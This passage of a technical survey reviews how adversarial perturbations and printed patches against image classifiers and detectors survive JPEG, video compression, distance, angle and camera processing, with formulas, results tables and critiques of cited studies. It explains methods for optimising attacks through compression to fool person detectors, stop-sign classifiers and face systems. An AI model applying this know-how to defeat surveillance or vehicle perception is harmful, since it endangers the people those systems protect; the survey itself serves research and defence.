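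An attacker who edits a file can look up *c* and push each coefficient just past its threshold. But a physical pattern shifts relative to the block grid whenever the camera moves, so its designer can only aim for one that survives compression on average.

### Substitutes for rounding

Rounding coefficients blocks the gradient just as rounding pixel values does, so attackers replace it with something they can differentiate.

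Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, proposed a cubic approximation in 2017. Writing ⌊*x*⌉ for the nearest whole number, it is

$$r_{\text{cubic}}(x)=\lfloor x\rceil+(x-\lfloor x\rceil)^3$$

The cubic approximation ⌊*x*⌉ + (*x* − ⌊*x*⌉)³ differs from true rounding by at most 0.125, and this maximum occurs halfway between two whole numbers. Its derivative is 3(*x* − ⌊*x*⌉)², which rises from zero at a whole number to 0.75 halfway to the next.

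A second substitute is a Fourier series, which Reich's review of earlier methods gives with ten terms:

$$r_{\text{Fourier}}(x)=x-\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{(-1)^{k+1}}{k\pi}\sin(2\pi kx)$$

More terms bring the curve closer to true rounding but make it ripple. With ten terms, the derivative swings between about −4.6 and 21.

An attack can add random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 instead of rounding. The noise imitates the size of the rounding error, and adding it has a derivative of 1. The straight-through estimator also uses a derivative of 1 but keeps the exact rounded output.

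For the fine pattern in the flat block, where *x* = 0.32, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Output for 0.32 | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rounding | 0 | 0 |
| Cubic | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Fourier, ten terms | 0.02 | −1.5 |
| Uniform noise | 0.32 on average | 1 |
| Straight-through | 0 | 1 |

Modelling the rounding error as noise greatly overestimates how well this pattern survives, since the real encoder erases it every time. The noise model is more accurate in textured blocks, where the rounding error does vary. The Fourier series gives a gradient of the wrong sign at this point.

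The choice between the cubic and straight-through methods affects which patterns the optimiser tends to produce. In the cubic method, fine detail usually has coefficients that are small relative to their quantisation steps, so their derivatives are close to zero. Coarse detail has smaller steps, so its coefficients, once divided by those steps, can fall anywhere between whole numbers, and their derivatives average 0.25. This biases the optimiser towards coarse patterns. In a perfectly flat block, however, the cubic gradient starts at exactly zero for every pattern the block lacks.

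The straight-through estimator treats all frequencies alike. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by the same quantisation step that the encoder divided it by, then inverts the cosine transform, so the gradient passes through the entire codec unchanged apart from the effects of chroma subsampling and clipping. The loss is still computed on the compressed picture, so it reflects a pattern's failure, but the optimiser keeps adjusting detail that the encoder will erase.

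Attackers can apply BPDA, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018, to the rounding alone or to the whole codec. Reich describes a method that rounds exactly but takes the gradient from a smooth, tanh-based curve. *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026), which tunes JPEG for neural networks, replaces rounding with a "soft" quantiser that is differentiable everywhere.

An accurate simulation of JPEG needs more than a good substitute for rounding. *Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier simulations left out other details. Standard JPEG rounds the entries of the quantisation table, keeps them between 1 and 255, and clips the decoded picture to valid pixel values. Adding these steps brought the simulated pictures closer to a standard encoder's by 3.47 decibels on average, which cuts the typical error by a third. Under strong compression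 the gain was 9.51 decibels, which cuts it by two thirds.

In an example from Reich's thesis, Shin and Song's version and the newer one were equally accurate at quality 50, with a typical error of just under 2 levels. At quality 1, the older version was off by about 32 levels and the newer one by 4. Much of this difference arises because Shin and Song's formula doesn't limit the values in the table. At quality 1 it multiplies the table by 50, which gives brightness steps of 500 or more, whereas a real encoder stops at 255. Few cameras compress that strongly, so the older version is probably adequate for most physical attacks.

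### JPEG as a defence

Because JPEG removes detail that people hardly notice, several researchers tried it as a defence against faint perturbations. Kurakin and colleagues had included JPEG among the transformations they tested. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) then varied the size of the perturbation while keeping the JPEG quality at 75. They shifted every pixel by 1, 5 or 10 levels in the direction that raised the error of the classifier OverFeat.

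On average, the classifier gave its top label a probability of about 0.6 on clean images. A perturbation of 1 level reduced this to below 0.15, and compression raised it to just over 0.4. Compression made almost no difference against perturbations of 5 or 10 levels.

The step sizes help explain this. A perturbation of ±1 with random signs has coefficients of about 1, while the brightness steps at quality 75 range from 5 to 61. For a perturbation of ±10, many coefficients exceed half a step.

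Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect as JPEG. They took the changes that JPEG had made, shuffled them across the image and added them to the perturbed image. This did not restore the original label, and its probability fell slightly. The benefit therefore depended on where JPEG made its changes, not just on their size.

In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues tested the full range of JPEG quality settings on small photographs and traffic signs. Stronger compression reversed more attacks up to a point, after which errors rose again, probably because compression artefacts also caused misclassifications. The team therefore retrained the network on compressed images, which they called vaccination, and combined several such networks. This corrected the great majority of the errors.

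Das and colleagues also tested DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the network. On the small photographs, its success fell most steeply at quality 100, where every quantisation step is 1 and rounding does little. They suggest that DeepFool mainly changes colour, which chroma subsampling then averages away. Another possible explanation is that a minimal perturbation only just fools the network, so almost any disturbance might undo it. Compressing the images without chroma subsampling would distinguish between the two explanations.

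Räber, Plesner and colleagues later reported, in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, that two neural-network compressors protected ImageNet classifiers, particularly Vision Transformers, from adversarial attacks better than JPEG did.

### Attacks that include the compression

These early defences faced attackers who ignored the compression. Shin and Song put their cubic version of JPEG in front of the classifier ResNet-50 and computed the perturbation through both. They tried to make the classifier assign a chosen wrong label to 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with a limit of 7 levels per pixel, and tested the results with a real JPEG encoder. The figures are the share of pictures that received the chosen label:

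| Compression during optimisation | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| Ensemble of all four | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

The attack tuned to JPEG quality 25 almost never worked on uncompressed pictures. This fits the worked example, where the same pattern can vanish at one quality and grow at another. The ensemble attack computes a gradient for each setting and gives more weight to the settings where the attack is still weak. At quality 25, it did slightly better than the attack made for that quality, but it also changed the pictures about 7% more.

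Defending with compression at quality 25 also reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures from 70.7% to 60.2%. Stronger compression would remove more of the perturbation, but also more of the information the classifier needs.

Later work also found that attacks depend on compression quality. In *Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018), attacks computed through an approximation of JPEG stopped working when the target did not use JPEG. *TAFIM* (2021) perturbs portraits so that face-editing software fails on them, and training it at one quality generalised poorly. It draws a new quality between 1 and 99 at every step, which is EOT with compression as the random transformation.

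*Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024) smooths the perturbation instead of simulating JPEG. Less of the perturbation then lies in the frequencies that JPEG discards, so the method does not depend on the quality setting.

*Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* (Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos, 2025) instead describes an attack that searches for the target's compression setting. It queries the target once for each picture and looks for the quality at which the perturbation works best. With the simulated quality fixed, apparently at 80, the attack succeeded in 66% of cases at quality 80, but 13% at quality 70 and 12% at quality 90. With the search, it succeeded in 64% to 66% of cases at all three. However, average distortion nearly doubled, so some of the improvement may come from stronger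 perturbations.

In a physical attack, the pattern is printed before the camera compresses the image. The attacker could examine the camera beforehand but cannot adjust the pattern for each picture. Sampling the compression quality at random when designing the pattern is therefore more suitable than searching for one value.

### MetaCloak-JPEG

*MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the straight-through estimator to optimise a perturbation that protects portraits from DreamBooth, which teaches an image generator to depict a person from a few photographs. The perturbation is meant to disrupt this training even after a social network has compressed the portraits. Most of the random transformations applied during optimisation include JPEG compression. The lowest permitted JPEG quality falls from 95 to 50 over the first half of the 200 steps, because strong compression at the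 start makes the gradients unstable.

Fardin and colleagues report that 91.3% of the perturbation survives compression, compared with about 35% at the start. Their measure compares the perturbation δ before compression with δ′, the difference between the compressed protected and unprotected pictures:

$$\sqrt{\cos(\delta,\delta')\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{\lVert\delta'\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}\right)}$$

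The square root makes the result look higher. Without it, 91.3% becomes 83% and 35% becomes 12%, which is still a large improvement.

The evidence that the surviving perturbation protects anyone is much weaker. Fardin and colleagues tested only four portraits and did not run DreamBooth on them. They measured the generator's denoising loss, which is high when the generator reconstructs a picture badly. Their method beat an older one, PhotoGuard, on this measure at all nine JPEG qualities tested, but it maximises this loss during optimisation, while PhotoGuard optimises a different objective. Its advantage was largest (0.21) at quality 100, where JPEG barely changes the image, and was only 0.02 at quality 60. The method may simply be better at raising the loss, with or without compression. They did not run it without the JPEG layer, which would have settled the question.

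Shin and Song made perturbations robust by passing gradients through JPEG nine years before Fardin and colleagues, who believe their own work is the first to do so. *TAFIM* had also already done it for portraits. Fardin and colleagues use a straight-through gradient, which ignores the quantisation step sizes and so contains no information about which frequencies survive, yet they present large gradients as proof that the optimiser receives this information. Their version of JPEG also leaves out chroma subsampling, so their survival figure may be too high for colour perturbations.

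### Compression by social networks

Social networks usually recompress uploaded images. In *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) uploaded pictures to Facebook, WeChat and QQ, downloaded them again and read their quantisation tables. They found that Facebook mostly used JPEG quality 92, and settled on 58 for WeChat and 85 for QQ. Facebook also shrinks pictures of more than 2,048 pixels and applies an unknown enhancement filter.

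The team then tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small perturbation, on several classifiers. It succeeded on every picture before the upload but on only 12% to 28% afterwards. Facebook's compression is mild, but it still defeated most of the attacks because the perturbation changed a typical pixel by less than half a level, while the quantization steps for brightness at quality 92 range from 2 to 19.

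To keep the attack working after an upload, Liu and colleagues trained a network on 3,000 pairs of uploaded and downloaded pictures to imitate the unknown processing, and added a JPEG layer after it. The layer used cubic rounding, which was more accurate than the Fourier series at every JPEG quality in their test on 1,000 images. The attack then minimised the combined loss on the picture before and after the simulated upload. Its success rate after a real upload rose to between 60% and 88%, and it still succeeded on every picture before the upload.

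Adding the explicit JPEG layer to the trained network raised success after the upload from 45% to 71% against ResNet-50 on Facebook, compared with 19% without any simulation. A network that has to learn compression from examples apparently misses part of its block structure. The JPEG layer alone achieved 64% after the upload but only 25% before it, because that version was optimised only for compressed pictures.

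Perturbations made for one social network transferred only partly to the others. Those made for Facebook against another classifier succeeded in 70% of cases on Facebook, 38% on WeChat and 47% on QQ. The tests used 50 to 200 pictures per social network, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

### Patches

A patch has enough contrast for even its fine detail to survive JPEG. A print that reflects between 4% and 80% of the light produces pixel levels between 59 and 230. If the finest pattern in a block spans that range, its DCT coefficient is about 340. At quality 50 this is just under 3.5 quantisation steps, which the encoder rounds to 3, so 87% of the contrast remains. JPEG damages colour more. Subsampling leaves a patch 20 pixels wide with only 10 colour values across, and the blocks at its edges mix its colours with the background.

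Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector*, measured the effect of JPEG on a patch made with the method of Thys and colleagues. They saved the patch as a JPEG file, loaded it again and pasted it onto people in 4,000 photographs. Their success rate is the share of people that the detector YOLOv3 missed:

| People in the picture | Original patch | Patch saved as JPEG |
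|---|---|---|
| All | 91.2% | 83.6% |
| Large | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| Medium | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| Small | 83.0% | 71.1% |

The detector missed 18% of people even without a patch, so compression removed about a tenth of the patch's real effect. Faint perturbations lost far more of their effect in Shin and Song's experiments.

The larger loss on small people is surprising. The patch file was 950 pixels wide, and a small person was at most about 180 pixels tall in the detector's input. Shrinking the patch that much should average out most of the detail that JPEG removes, so compression should have little effect. The software may have shrunk the patch by sampling a few pixels instead of averaging all of them, which would let fine detail affect the result.

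Lei and colleagues also trained a patch to rely on coarser patterns by weighting its frequencies early in training. They report that JPEG compression reduced its success by less, from 93.7% to 88.0%. But the four figures for this patch after compression are within 0.01 percentage points of those given elsewhere in the paper for an uncompressed variant. One of the two rows is probably a copying error, so the claimed resistance to JPEG is doubtful.

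The test also applies compression at the wrong stage. A camera photographs the patch and then compresses the whole picture, in which the patch may be only a few compression blocks wide. Lei and colleagues also do not state the JPEG quality. Their figures show that compression can make patches somewhat less effective, but they are a poor estimate of how much effectiveness a printed patch loses in a camera.

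### Video codecs

Surveillance and vehicle cameras often send compressed video. Like JPEG, codecs such as H.264 and its successor H.265 split the picture into blocks, transform them and round the coefficients. The main difference is that they predict most blocks from frames they have already encoded.

For each block *B*, the encoder searches an earlier frame for a similar area and uses it as the prediction *P*. It stores the shift between the two, called the motion vector, and encodes only the residual *B* − *P*. With *T* for the transform and Δ for the step size, the decoded block is

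$$\hat B=P+T^{-1}\!\left(\Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{T(B-P)}{\Delta}\right)\right),\qquad \Delta\approx 2^{(QP-4)/6}$$

The quantisation parameter (*QP*) ranges from 0 to 51 for ordinary video, and raising it by 6 doubles the quantisation step. The encoder occasionally inserts a keyframe, which it encodes without reference to other frames so that playback can start there.

Suppose a faint pattern in a still scene has a coefficient of 32, and the encoder uses a *QP* of 42, which gives a step of about 81. In the keyframe, 32/81 rounds to zero and the pattern disappears. The next frame's prediction lacks the pattern, so the residual is again 32 and again rounds to zero. The pattern stays missing until the step becomes smaller or noise pushes the residual over the threshold. The patch from the last example, with a coefficient of 340, keeps about 95% of its contrast in the keyframe,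 and prediction carries it into later frames.

Motion makes prediction harder. A motion vector can describe a rigid patch sliding sideways, but a printed shirt also folds and turns. The encoder must then either use bits to encode the residual or produce a less accurate picture.

Rate control adjusts the *QP* to keep the video within a target size, which limits how many bits the encoder can use. At 4 megabits per second and 30 frames per second, an average frame gets about 133,000 bits, or 0.06 bits per pixel for a picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. If a camera on a car starts moving and the whole background changes, rate control raises the *QP*, and a patch loses detail even if it has not changed. The effect of compression on the patch therefore depends on the rest of the view, as it does with auto-exposure.

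Prediction also carries errors from one decoded frame into the next, so a success rate measured over 150 consecutive frames reflects far fewer than 150 independent trials. Separate recordings better show how reliable an attack is.

Motion search and the choice of block sizes are discrete decisions, so an attacker cannot differentiate through them. The simplest workaround is to encode and decode the simulated video, treat the difference between the decoded and simulated video as fixed noise, and pass the gradient through unchanged. Reich points out that for JPEG this is equivalent to applying the straight-through estimator to the whole codec. Drawing the *QP* at random would make the pattern less dependent on one bit rate.

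Thys and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and *ARMOR* all report printed patches that worked when filmed, so a patch can survive whatever compression the cameras applied. Their results combine the effect of the codec with those of the lens, the sensor and motion, so they do not show how much the codec contributed. Measuring that would require running the detector on the same footage before and after encoding, at several bit rates.

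## Which capture effects destroy perturbations most often

Blur, compression and other effects that remove or alter fine detail weaken faint perturbations most, while changes in brightness and contrast weaken them least. Patches lose the most effectiveness when they appear small in the image or are photographed at a steep angle. Overexposure can also defeat a patch, but only if it clips large areas of the patch. Most of the evidence for this ranking comes from simulation, and no study appears to have measured every stage on the same camera.

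### Photographs of faint perturbations

Kurakin and colleagues measured the loss with a real camera in 2016. They perturbed ImageNet pictures to fool the classifier Inception v3, printed them on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone, in normal indoor light and roughly straight on. Codes in the corners of each sheet let software straighten and crop the pictures. Each experiment used 102 images, and the team did not adapt the perturbations to the camera.

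They compared three attacks. The "fast" method is the single step of size ε described earlier. The basic iterative method takes many steps of one level each and recomputes the gradient after every step. The least-likely-class method takes the same small steps, but towards the label that the classifier considers least probable. These are the results for ε = 16:

| Attack | Recognised as files | Recognised in photographs | Destruction rate |
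|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The least-likely-class attack was the strongest on files but the weakest in photographs. It lowered the classifier's accuracy on photographed prints by only 11 percentage points, from 71.1% on the accompanying clean prints, whereas the one-step attack lowered accuracy by 43 points. The destruction rates are based on roughly 50 images for the one-step attack and 75 for the least-likely-class attack, but the difference between them is far too large to be due to chance.

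Smaller perturbations were more fragile. The destruction rate of the one-step attack rose from 12.5% at ε = 16 to 61.1% at ε = 2.

In practice, these rates also stay below 100% even when photographing removes almost all of an attack's effect, because the classifier gets some photographs wrong whether or not they contain a perturbation. For the least-likely-class attack at ε = 4, the destruction rate was 90.3%, although the classifier's accuracy was nearly the same on photographed adversarial prints (75.8%) as on photographed clean ones (76.8%).

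### Why finer optimisation is more fragile

Part of the explanation is that the iterative attacks change many pixels by much less than the one-step attack does. At ε = 16 they take 20 steps of one level, so a pixel only reaches the limit if its gradient points the same way in almost every step. The one-step attack moves every pixel by 16 levels, so the camera has more to remove.

The iterative attacks also adapt each step to the effect of the previous ones, so the final change to one pixel may help only if other pixels have exactly the right values, and a camera disturbs all of them. The one-step attack succeeds only where the network's error stays high after one long move in a fixed direction, so the errors it finds probably tend to persist over a wider range of pixel values.

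A second set of photographs supports this explanation. Kurakin and colleagues selected images that the classifier recognised when clean and got wrong with at least 80% confidence after the attack. The destruction rate rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative attack and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class attack, but fell from 12.5% to 5.1% for the one-step attack. The team suggests that iterative methods often reach high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" that photography breaks. An attacker who picks the patterns with the highest confidence in simulation may therefore pick the most fragile ones.

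The destruction rate makes the one-step attack look somewhat more robust than it is, because it counts only images on which the attack initially fooled the classifier. The one-step attack did so on far fewer images, presumably the easiest ones. But it also did best across all the photographs, a comparison that avoids this selection.

### Simulating one effect at a time

Printing and photographing an image combines many effects, so Kurakin and colleagues also applied five of them separately, in software, to 1,000 images with ε = 16. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the one-step and basic iterative perturbations, and less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80% to 90% for the iterative attacks. Given the ceiling on the destruction rate in the photographs, this may be close to a total loss.

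Brightness and contrast do little harm because, unless pixels clip, they only rescale the perturbation along with the picture.

The effect of noise is harder to reconcile with the earlier calculation, in which a faint perturbation survived even in dim light because the network could average over many pixels. That calculation assumed that each pixel's change pushes the output in the same direction regardless of its neighbours, which may not hold for iterative perturbations. The effect also depends on the strength of the simulated noise, and a camera in good light adds only one or two levels. Noise is therefore a serious threat to finely optimised perturbations in principle, but a real camera may rarely add enough of it.

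Degrading an image more does not always help the network under attack. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested perturbations of 2 to 8 levels that hide AI-generated images from detectors. JPEG compression at quality 90, or a slight blur, helped the detectors a little. Stronger compression and blur cancelled this benefit because they also made the detectors themselves less accurate.

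### Robustness to noise carries over to other effects

An attacker may not have to simulate every effect separately. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, optimised perturbations to withstand only Gaussian noise. At each step they added 20 different noise images to the picture and averaged the gradients:

$$G=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla J(x+\xi_i),\qquad \xi_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),\qquad m=20,\;\sigma=15$$

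Here *J* is the network's error, *x* is the current adversarial picture, and σ is measured in pixel levels. The perturbations had much lower destruction rates than ordinary ones under rotation, noise, blur and JPEG compression.

The mathematics suggests why. For small σ, averaging over the noise gives approximately

$$\mathbb E\big[J(x+\xi)\big]\approx J(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial x_i^2}$$

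At a narrow peak of the error, the second derivatives are large and negative, so the average error around the peak is low. Maximising this average therefore moves the optimiser towards broad peaks. JPEG compression or a mild blur moves the picture a short distance in some other direction, and the error is likely to stay high if the peak is broad.

But the test doesn't isolate robustness to noise, because Wu, Zhu and colleagues computed the perturbations on DenseNet121 and tested them on ResNet34. In a separate comparison with the same two networks, averaging raised the share of images that ResNet34 misclassified from 59.9% to 87.2% before any transformation. The perturbations may therefore have survived partly because they fooled ResNet34 by a wider margin. Such robustness also has limits, because a strong blur removes fine detail however broad the peak is.

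### The dispute over distance

Kurakin and colleagues photographed their prints from roughly one position. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) argued that this missed the attacker's main obstacle, which is that a car sees a road sign from many distances and angles.

They perturbed pictures of stop signs to fool the detector YOLO and a separate traffic-sign classifier, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them with a webcam from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The limit was 51 levels for the one-step attack, so the changes were easy to see. A third attack, L-BFGS, searches for a small change that produces the error. The destruction rates were:

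| Network | Attack | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | One step | 78% | 82% |
| Detector | Iterative | 32% | 86% |
| Detector | L-BFGS | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier | One step | 70% | 22% |
| Classifier | Iterative | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 90% | 100% |

Greater distance usually weakened the attack, but it made the one-step attack on the classifier much stronger. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the one-step attack's coarser pattern, which a camera can still resolve at longer range. They conclude that a perturbation works best at one distance and weakens as the camera moves closer or further away.

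The exception rests on very few signs. The published percentages match whole numbers of signs if the team counted only signs the network recognised on an unaltered print at the same distance. That would mean 65 signs at 0.5 metres and 28 at 1.5 metres for the detector, and 20 and 9 for the classifier. The classifier's fall from 70% to 22% would then be from 14 of 20 signs to 2 of 9, which could partly be chance. The detector's rise from 32% to 86% would be from 21 of 65 signs to 24 of 28, which is much firmer evidence.

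Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely erred. In one run it misclassified a perturbed sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the others. The team reasoned that a car could take a majority vote over many frames, and asked whether anyone could make a pattern that would fool the detector from most viewpoints. If not, they thought adversarial examples might have little practical importance.

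Athalye and colleagues answered with EOT. They tested 1,000 perturbed images, each under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation, shift, brightness and noise, and the classifier gave the chosen label in 96.4% of cases on average. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the average was 83.4%. Besides the turtle, they printed a baseball. In 100 photographs of it, the classifier gave the label "espresso" 59 times, another wrong label 31 times and the correct label 10 times.

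The two sets of results are compatible. Lu and colleagues showed that changes in viewpoint destroy most perturbations designed without allowing for them, and Athalye and colleagues showed that a designer can allow for them. Athalye and colleagues did not repeat the drive or attack a detector, so they left open how well such patterns would work on the road. Patches later fooled detectors in tests from a moving vehicle, such as the stop-sign experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

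### Patches: scale first, then angle

In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) compared how scale, rotation and location affect adversarial patches. They optimised a patch for each of 100 target labels against the ResNet50 classifier and pasted each one into 512 images. In each experiment, they limited the range of one transformation during optimisation, then tested the patch over the full range.

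Scale had the largest effect. Success dropped sharply once the patch was narrower than about 30% of the image's edge. For the camera in the earlier examples, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and frames 1,080 pixels high, a 40-centimetre patch drops below that threshold beyond about 1.2 metres. The threshold applies to a model that classifies the whole image. A detector works on smaller areas, so a patch can hide a person from it while covering much less of the frame.

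Patches optimised at large sizes also worked better at small sizes than patches optimised at small sizes did at large ones. Fendley and colleagues suggest that a large patch has so many pixels that no single one matters much, so the optimiser produces broader patterns that survive shrinking.

Optimising a patch over more rotation angles lowered its best performance but raised its average. Location mattered less, although not for every label. For the 15 labels of middling difficulty, patches trained at random locations succeeded in 90% of cases on the part of the image most important to the classifier, and 77% on the least important part. The choice of label mattered more than location. With random locations throughout, success was 95% for the 15 easiest labels and 35% for the 15 hardest.

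All of these tests were digital. When a real camera captures a more distant object, lens blur, noise and compression also act on fewer pixels, so distance may have a larger effect than scale alone.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* tried to measure the effects of distance and viewing angle under controlled conditions. A screen in front of cardboard figures displayed each patch in the same position, with a black screen and random noise as controls. The team varied the distance and moved the viewing angle by up to 45 degrees to each side and 20 degrees up and down. The patches only roughly followed the expected steady decline away from a frontal view, and some still had an effect at the extreme angles. The team suspects that losses in the imaging process and the ambient light caused the irregular jumps in the results. Moiré from the screen is another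 possible cause.

Moving the camera closer can make a patch less effective. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, photographed people with a 24-centimetre printed patch and found it more effective at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres. They ran only 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, so small differences are unreliable.

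*Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026) also examined distance and angle. In digital tests of its printed number-plate frame, leaving out the smoothness penalty made the attack more sensitive to viewing conditions on one measure.

### Distance and angle in real photographs

*AdvScene* provides the most detailed recent measurements of viewpoint. Its designers reconstruct a real scene from photographs, attach a patch to an object in the reconstruction and render it from any position. To check the method, they also stuck printed patches on seven real objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs of each scene. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label. The success rates in the real photographs were:

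| Distance | Angle below 15° | 15° to 45° | 45° or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | not reported |

Success from the front was about the same up to 3 metres and then fell by more than half. The effect of angle is less clear. Attacks viewed from a steep angle almost never succeeded from under 1 metre, but they succeeded most often of all between 1 and 3 metres. Geometry alone can hardly explain this. The photographs for each combination of distance and angle probably come from different mixtures of the seven scenes, so some of these apparent effects may be due to the objects.

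Averaged over all photographs, the renderings predicted a success rate of 46.0%, close to the real 45.3%. But from the front beyond 3 metres, they predicted 42.2%, and the real rate was 24.7%. *AdvScene* attributes this error to the small number of pixels on the target, which makes flaws in the reconstruction matter more. Camera effects missing from the renderings could also contribute.

The team then tested which random transformations help during optimisation. Patches trained only on geometric changes did nearly as well across viewing angles as those trained on all the transformations. Patches trained only on blur, noise and JPEG compression, or only on downscaling and rounding, almost always failed. These failures are weak evidence that camera effects hardly matter, because all the patches faced large changes of viewpoint in the test, and a patch that can't withstand those fails whatever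 else it can withstand. The test also used renderings without motion blur, changes of lighting or sensor processing. Comparing the full set of transformations with geometry alone is a fairer test of the camera effects, and the full set worked over a wider range of distances.

### The measurements side by side

Two more studies from 2026 tested compression and noise on visible patterns, both in simulation. *DRIFT* (2026) put patches in front of models that control robots. At JPEG quality 75 or higher, the attack's success rate was 75% to 100% on two sets of tasks. At or below a quality of about 50 to 60, it fell to between 0% and 12% on three sets. Optimising the patch through the compression raised the success rate at quality 50 from 2% to 28.7%. High contrast therefore allows a patch to survive JPEG but doesn't guarantee it.

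*FIDA* (2026) used changes to facial appearance as triggers against face-analysis networks. The triggers withstood mild blur and the tested noise, but stronger blur and JPEG compression made them much less effective.

The table combines these results with measurements from earlier sections. An arrow shows the attack's success rate before and after the effect, unless the row gives a destruction rate.

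| Effect | Perturbation | Measured loss | Camera or simulation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing and photography | Faint, one step | 12.5% destroyed | Camera | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Printing and photography | Faint, least-likely class | 72.2% destroyed | Camera | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Brightness, contrast | Faint | Under 5% destroyed; under 20% for least-likely class | Simulation | Kurakin and colleagues |
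| Blur, noise, JPEG | Faint, iterative | Up to 80–90% destroyed | Simulation | Kurakin and colleagues |
| JPEG, quality 75 | Faint, chosen label | 99.2% → 9.6% | Simulation | Shin and Song |
| Distance, 0.5 to 1.5 m | Visible changes across a sign, iterative | 32% destroyed, then 86% | Camera | Lu and colleagues |
| Overexposure | Patch | Effect lost once the picture clipped | Camera | Schack and colleagues |
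| 3×3 Gaussian blur | Patch, unrestricted brightness | 89.4% → 47.8% | Simulation | Shao |
| JPEG, quality not stated | Patch against a person detector | 91.2% → 83.6% | Simulation | Lei and colleagues |
| JPEG, quality 50–60 or lower | Patch against robot models | Down to 0–12% | Simulation | *DRIFT* |
| Distance, under 1 m to over 3 m | Patch, seen from the front | 62.6% → 24.7% | Camera | *AdvScene* |

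Demosaicing and denoising have no row of their own. The closest measurements, by Phan and colleagues, mainly compare whole ISPs.

### Why the rows are hard to compare

Each researcher chose how strong to make the effect. A 3×3 blur is mild compared with what a moving camera can produce, while JPEG quality 25 is heavier compression than a good camera would usually apply. Almost any effect could rank first if its setting were strong enough. A fair ranking needs to compare effects at severities that real cameras produce, or at least at settings that reduce recognition of clean pictures equally.

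The measures also differ. Kurakin and colleagues count a perturbation as destroyed only when the classifier returns to the correct label, whereas Shin and Song count a failure whenever the classifier gives any label except the chosen one. A photograph given some other wrong label would therefore count as a surviving attack in the first study and a failed attack in the second. Lu and colleagues seem to exclude signs that the network missed without any perturbation, which avoids the ceiling that affects Kurakin and colleagues' rates.

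How much an attack loses also depends heavily on whether it simulated the effect, and most of the losses in the table are for attacks that did not. Shin and Song's attack lost little at JPEG quality 75 once the optimisation included compression, so their row only measures how much JPEG harms an attack optimised without it.

Effects also interact. Suppose a denoiser and a JPEG encoder each erase the same faint stripes. Either one looks decisive when added to a perfect camera, because it destroys the attack, but looks harmless when removed from a complete camera, because the other still erases the stripes. Noise and motion blur are also linked, because the shutter time affects both.

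Few camera experiments separate the effects of the capture stages. Moving a camera back, for example, changes the pattern's scale, its focus and the number of compression blocks it covers, all together. Biton and colleagues blamed both the printer and noise between frames, but did not remove either to see whether the patch regained its effect.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would start from RAW images of printed patterns and two controls, the bare object and a patch of random noise. Researchers could then run the same images through a software ISP and an encoder, switching off one stage at a time, so the scene, print and viewpoint would be identical in every comparison.

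Software cannot switch off the effects that occur before the RAW image, but careful photography can reduce most of them:

- **Noise:** averaging 50 frames of a still scene lowers random noise by a factor of about seven.
- **Motion blur:** a tripod and a still object remove it, and moving the object at a measured speed brings it back.
- **Clipping:** a shorter exposure keeps the bright areas below the maximum.
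- **Demosaicing:** some cameras can shift the sensor by one pixel between exposures, so that every point gets a reading in all three colours.

Shutter times, gains and compression settings should come from recordings made with the kind of camera under study, such as a week of footage from a car or a shop. This would give each effect a realistic severity and preserve how the effects vary together.

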